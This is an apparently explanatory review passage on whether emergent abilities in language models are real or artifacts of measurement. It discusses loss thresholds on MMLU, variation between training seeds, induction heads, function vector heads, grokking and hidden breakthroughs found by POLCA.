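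Two of their results suggest that format is not the whole explanation. Scores on RACE, a reading comprehension test with a similar prompt format to MMLU, improved from the start, and they attribute the difference to difficulty. GSM8K has no answer letters, yet scores on it began to improve at about the same loss as on MMLU. Neither result is decisive. RACE supplies a passage to read, which may make it easier to match an option to the question, and exact-match scoring could explain why GSM8K scores were flat at first. But if format explains the MMLU pattern and exact-match scoring explains the GSM8K one, it is something of a coincidence that both began to improve near a loss of 2.2.

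### What a flat average can hide

A model can also raise the probability of the right answer without getting better at choosing it. Suppose this probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 as a model grows, while the combined probability of the three wrong options rises from 0.03 to 0.08. The right answer's share then falls from 25% to 20%. Du and colleagues raise this problem with a 2023 study by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, which found that the probability of correct options rose smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Xia's team also found that the probability of wrong options rose, and that the two probabilities diverged only at the end of training.

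The same problem caused the weak link between compute and multiple-choice scores that Schaeffer and colleagues found in their 2024 follow-up to the mirage paper. Converting the rescaled probabilities to accuracy weakened that link further. In their example, a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It is correct if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other three options, but wrong if all of it falls on one of them.

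Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is about as probable as the right answer. The probability on the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude even when the probability on the right answer was the same. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling trend to every wrong option on every question, but do not know whether such trends would extrapolate. Their result concerns how closely scores follow compute, and does not show that scores change sharply.

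Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found opposing trends within the flat part of the curve. They tested 56 existing models on six multiple-choice tasks and grouped the questions by difficulty. Their continuous metric is based on the right answer's share of the probability and ignores how the rest is divided among the wrong options. As compute increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and then rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out below the threshold, and the overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on easy questions began their second rise. Even under the continuous metric, the average score rose sharply on MMLU and on arithmetic, though it rose smoothly on questions in Persian.

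One hard question asks what heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options, and Wu and Lo think the models overlooked the "doesn't". Some of the pattern may instead come from how the questions were sorted, because a question counted as easy if models below the threshold did well on it. If those models tended to favour A, questions with the answer A would look easy, and scores on them would drop as the preference faded.

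Wu and Lo used the two trends to forecast accuracy. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones. They then extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy above the threshold, which a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy missed. This is evidence that results from models below a threshold can help predict performance above it. But Wu and Lo picked the threshold by eye from a graph that included the larger models, so the method works for someone who already knows that accuracy is about to rise.

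### Variation between training runs

These curves usually come from one training run per model size. To see whether results would differ between runs, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, which affects the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not. A plot of score against size could show a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seed.

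The scores still formed two clusters under a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring did not cause the clustering. Under exact match, an answer is wrong if any token is wrong, so the researchers used the loss on the worst-predicted token in each sum as a continuous counterpart. The losses on MMLU answers also formed two clusters in the experiment with the partly reset Qwen models, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).

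As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually, even where the most common score jumped. So the mirage claim is roughly right about the average over many runs but wrong about an individual model. The whole distribution also changed abruptly once, when highly successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or two attention heads per layer. This happened at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score, so training several small models with different seeds might give early warning of an ability that a single run would miss.

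The study also raises a problem for the loss threshold. In the Qwen experiment, the overall training loss formed one smooth cluster while the loss on MMLU answers did not, which suggests that runs with very similar training loss can have different abilities. Du and colleagues trained one model per configuration, so they could not have seen this variation between runs. But resetting part of a small model and retraining it briefly is very different from full pretraining, and large models may vary less.

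### Thousands of models at once

Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, object that claims about emergence rest on too few models. They collected results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They modelled score against parameter count, allowing for architecture and type of training. Sun and Wang (2025) extended the analysis to 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. The curves were continuous but often wavy, and gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

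The method behind this result was poorly suited to detecting turning points like those Du and colleagues found on MMLU and GSM8K, so the two findings may not conflict. It fits smooth curves, which tend to round off a kink or a jump. It also pools model families that trained on different amounts and kinds of text and so would reach a given level of ability at different sizes. Even if every family had a sharp threshold, the combined curve would rise gradually. Only 13.5% of the first 1,186 models were plain pretrained ones, and most of the rest had been through further training that can change benchmark scores. The leaderboard results are good evidence that parameter count alone does not determine when a model gains an ability, which is why Du and colleagues chose loss as their axis.

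## Abrupt changes inside training runs

Du and colleagues found their thresholds by testing the same models repeatedly during training, but they looked only at the models' answers. Other researchers have also examined the networks' internals during single training runs, and in a few cases they have seen a specific mechanism form within a short stretch of training.

### How an induction head works

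The best-known case is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. Researchers write this as [A][B] ... [A] → [B].

The mechanism needs two attention heads in successive layers. Suppose a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "leys", and the text has now reached "D", "urs" for the second time.

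1. In the first layer, one head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position that holds the first "leys" now also carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. In the next layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with this copied information at every earlier position. The best match is the position of the first "leys", so the head raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

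The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A single ordinary layer cannot implement it, because its attention heads can match the current token only against earlier tokens themselves, not against the tokens that preceded them.

### The change in Anthropic's models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. The largest had 13 billion parameters. The team, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to know how much a model's predictions benefit from having more text to read, so they defined an in-context learning score:

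score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is negative when later tokens are easier to predict, but the paper usually reports only its size. In models with at least two layers, the size stayed below 0.15 for about the first 2.5 billion training tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. Since loss is a negative logarithm, a gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Before the change, the ratio was below 1.2.

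Induction heads formed in the same window. The researchers detected them with a separate test of how a head behaves on repeated random sequences. The overall loss curve also had a visible bump. Because that curve averages over every kind of text, the bump implies a widespread change in the model's predictions.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the team altered the architecture. An attention head finds matches by comparing the current token with a "key" at each earlier position. In the altered models, each key was a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

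new key at position j = s · key at j + (1 − s) · key at j − 1

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1. The keys then contain information about the preceding token, so one layer is enough for an induction head. With this modification, one-layer models went through the change, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

Olsson and colleagues also disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times and measured the effect. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They graded their evidence by type of model. In the table, MLP layers are the parts of a standard transformer that process each position separately.

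| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is weaker for large models because the team did not disable heads in them and had only about 15 snapshots of each. Those snapshots came at doubling intervals, and the window from 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so several changes could seem to coincide just because they fell between the same two snapshots. The small models had 200 evenly spaced snapshots, which makes their abrupt change much more convincing.

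### A jump without a harsh metric

This change is hard to explain as an artifact of measurement. Each loss in the score is for a single token, so there is no long answer to produce the p^L effect and no cut-off between right and wrong. Choosing positions other than 50 and 500 did not change the conclusions. The test for induction heads measures where a head attends and does not depend on the model's answers.

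Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) compared metrics more directly in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They tracked how well a 125-million-parameter model completed repeated sequences, measuring both accuracy and the right token's average rank among all 50,257 possible tokens. Unlike accuracy, the average rank improves when the right token moves from last place to second. Both measures changed abruptly, but accuracy rose slightly later, which suggests that the all-or-nothing metric delayed the jump without creating it.

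The change may still have gradual components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions added up to a sharp change in the model as a whole.

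The bigger weakness of this reply to the mirage paper is that the change happens during training, while the paper's claim concerns model size. After the change, two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score. A graph of score against size would therefore show one step, between one layer and two, and then a flat line. That step is a real threshold in the architecture, but it occurs at far smaller sizes than the thresholds in Wei's 2022 paper.

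### Forecasting when induction heads form

The change is also predictable. Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings are enough to forecast it: the batch size B, which is the number of text sequences the model processes before each parameter update, and the context length C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. Induction heads begin to form after about N tokens of training, where

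N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the three factors are about 573,800, 5.74 and 13.9. Their product is about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. A larger batch requires more tokens but fewer updates.

The researchers fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size had no significant effect (p = 0.966). The correlation somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, since the number of tokens equals updates × B × C by definition, and both B and C varied widely. In a stricter test, the team repeatedly set aside a fifth of the models and predicted how many updates those models would need. These predictions explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. All the models above 350 million parameters shared one batch size and one context length, so the evidence for the exponents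 comes mostly from small models.

Researchers can forecast this sharp change before training starts, which supports the mirage side's view that new abilities should be predictable. But they could make the forecast only because they already knew about induction heads and had measured when the heads formed in dozens of earlier runs, and no such measurements exist for an ability that has not yet appeared.

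### Which ability changed

"In-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that this ability depends mainly on other heads, called function vector heads. These heads produce a compact code for the task the examples illustrate. Adding that code to the network's internal activity can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

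Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads and function vector heads separately in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads have properties of both types, so the researchers also ran a version that left those heads intact. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also strong function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads reduced it far more. Olsson's score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models.

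Induction heads and function vector heads also develop differently. In the Pythia models, induction heads strengthened sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads formed, and kept rising gradually. So the formation of induction heads, the clearest abrupt change inside language models, did not suddenly produce the few-shot ability that made GPT-3 famous. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that it may still be a necessary step, because many function vector heads started out as induction heads.

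### Grokking and hidden progress

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found a longer delay in much smaller networks. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers start again at 0 after 96, much as hours start again after 12. The network trained on half the table and reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 updates. On the other half, it made almost no progress until 100,000 updates and did not reach nearly perfect accuracy until close to a million.

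All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the delay. Loss on the half of the data not used in training, a continuous metric, got worse between about 100 and 100,000 updates and then began to improve. It is less clear how sudden the improvement was, because the familiar graph has a logarithmic axis that compresses the stretch from 100,000 to a million updates, which is nine-tenths of the run.

Grokking also depends heavily on the training setup. When Power and colleagues trained on a larger share of the table, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose closer together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tables.

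Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle. On a clock, for example, 8 + 7 means starting at 8 and moving forward seven hours, which gives 3. The calculation can use a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

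Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far round the circle each unit goes. The network combined several values of w to identify the answer.

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. They found three continuous phases: the network memorised the training examples, gradually built the general algorithm, and then lost the memorising components. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, says that performance jumps in the last phase because the memorised answers interfere with the general algorithm until then.

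Boaz Barak, who proposed the hurdle analogy, and several colleagues had reported similar hidden progress in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained networks to determine whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions in a string of random bits was odd or even. Knowing all but one of those positions doesn't help, because the bit in the remaining position is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy and loss can therefore both stay flat for a long time while training steadily strengthens the network's response to the right positions.

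Defenders of the mirage claim can cite these results as smooth progress behind an apparent jump, but the smooth quantity here is inside the network, and a continuous score of the outputs does not reveal it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found smooth progress by rescoring models' outputs. Nanda's team had to study a fully trained network before they knew what to measure. The parity result also means that a flat curve under a continuous metric, such as the one Du and colleagues found on MMLU, does not prove that a model is learning nothing relevant.

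### Breakthroughs hidden in an average

Grokking experiments use a single narrow task. In a language model, a smooth average loss could hide many sudden drops. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looked for such drops without deciding beforehand which skills to test.

Their method, POLCA, splits the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, then divides the change in that example's loss among different directions in which the parameters can move. For a small step of training,

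change in loss along a direction ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

plus a small correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the loss surface curves most strongly. They then grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction, on the assumption that those examples need the same skill.

They tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, a task that can require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped the output digits by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of the digits in any group involved carrying. When they used POLCA, 97% of the digits in one group did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups whose members shared a grammatical construction.

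The addition result is good evidence that the method finds real skills that the loss curves obscure, but weaker evidence that the model acquires them suddenly. The researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, which even a gentle curve has. About 36% of the POLCA groups had breakthroughs after the average loss had levelled off, but that figure depends on when the changes came, not how steep they were. Some of the sharp drops also appear only after the loss is split by direction, while the ordinary loss on the same examples stays smooth. A defender of the mirage claim could fairly say that the choice of measure again affects how sudden learning looks.

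### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language model training usually uses each piece of text about once, whereas grokking experiments repeat a small dataset many times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay between memorisation and generalisation in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten checkpoints and counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. They then briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on maths, code, commonsense and specialist questions.

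Li and colleagues report "local" grokking, in which the model grokked different groups of data at different times rather than all at once. They grouped passages by when the model memorised them and matched each group with similar test questions. In the four maths groups they display, accuracy on the test questions rose sharply some time after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model memorised later.

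The jumps are weak evidence of sudden learning because the researchers grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right. Any group formed this way will show a jump at that point, even if accuracy on the whole benchmark rises steadily. The scores were also all-or-nothing, and ten checkpoints are too few to show how fast a change was. The delay is more interesting than the jump, though it depends on how well the passages and questions match.

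Long training does not always produce grokking, even on simple arithmetic. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a single run in which a model with about 10 million parameters trained for 1.5 million steps. The model got about 98% of familiar kinds of sums right, but none of the 40 sums containing a combination of digits that the researchers had held out of training. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

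Their review also addresses the mirage claim, concluding that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in losses on individual examples and inside models during single training runs. This is a reasonable response to the broad claim that emergence is always an artifact, although the studies it cites vary in strength. Du and colleagues' result is more a bend in a curve than a jump, and the POLCA study shares an author, Naomi Saphra, with the review.

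Induction heads provide stronger support, as does work on grammar by Chen and colleagues (2024), which the review also describes. In models trained to fill in missing words, attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed during a sharp drop in loss, before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those heads delayed the improvement. Experiments like this connect an internal change to a later ability, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers found nearly all such early signs only after training had finished. They consider it an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.
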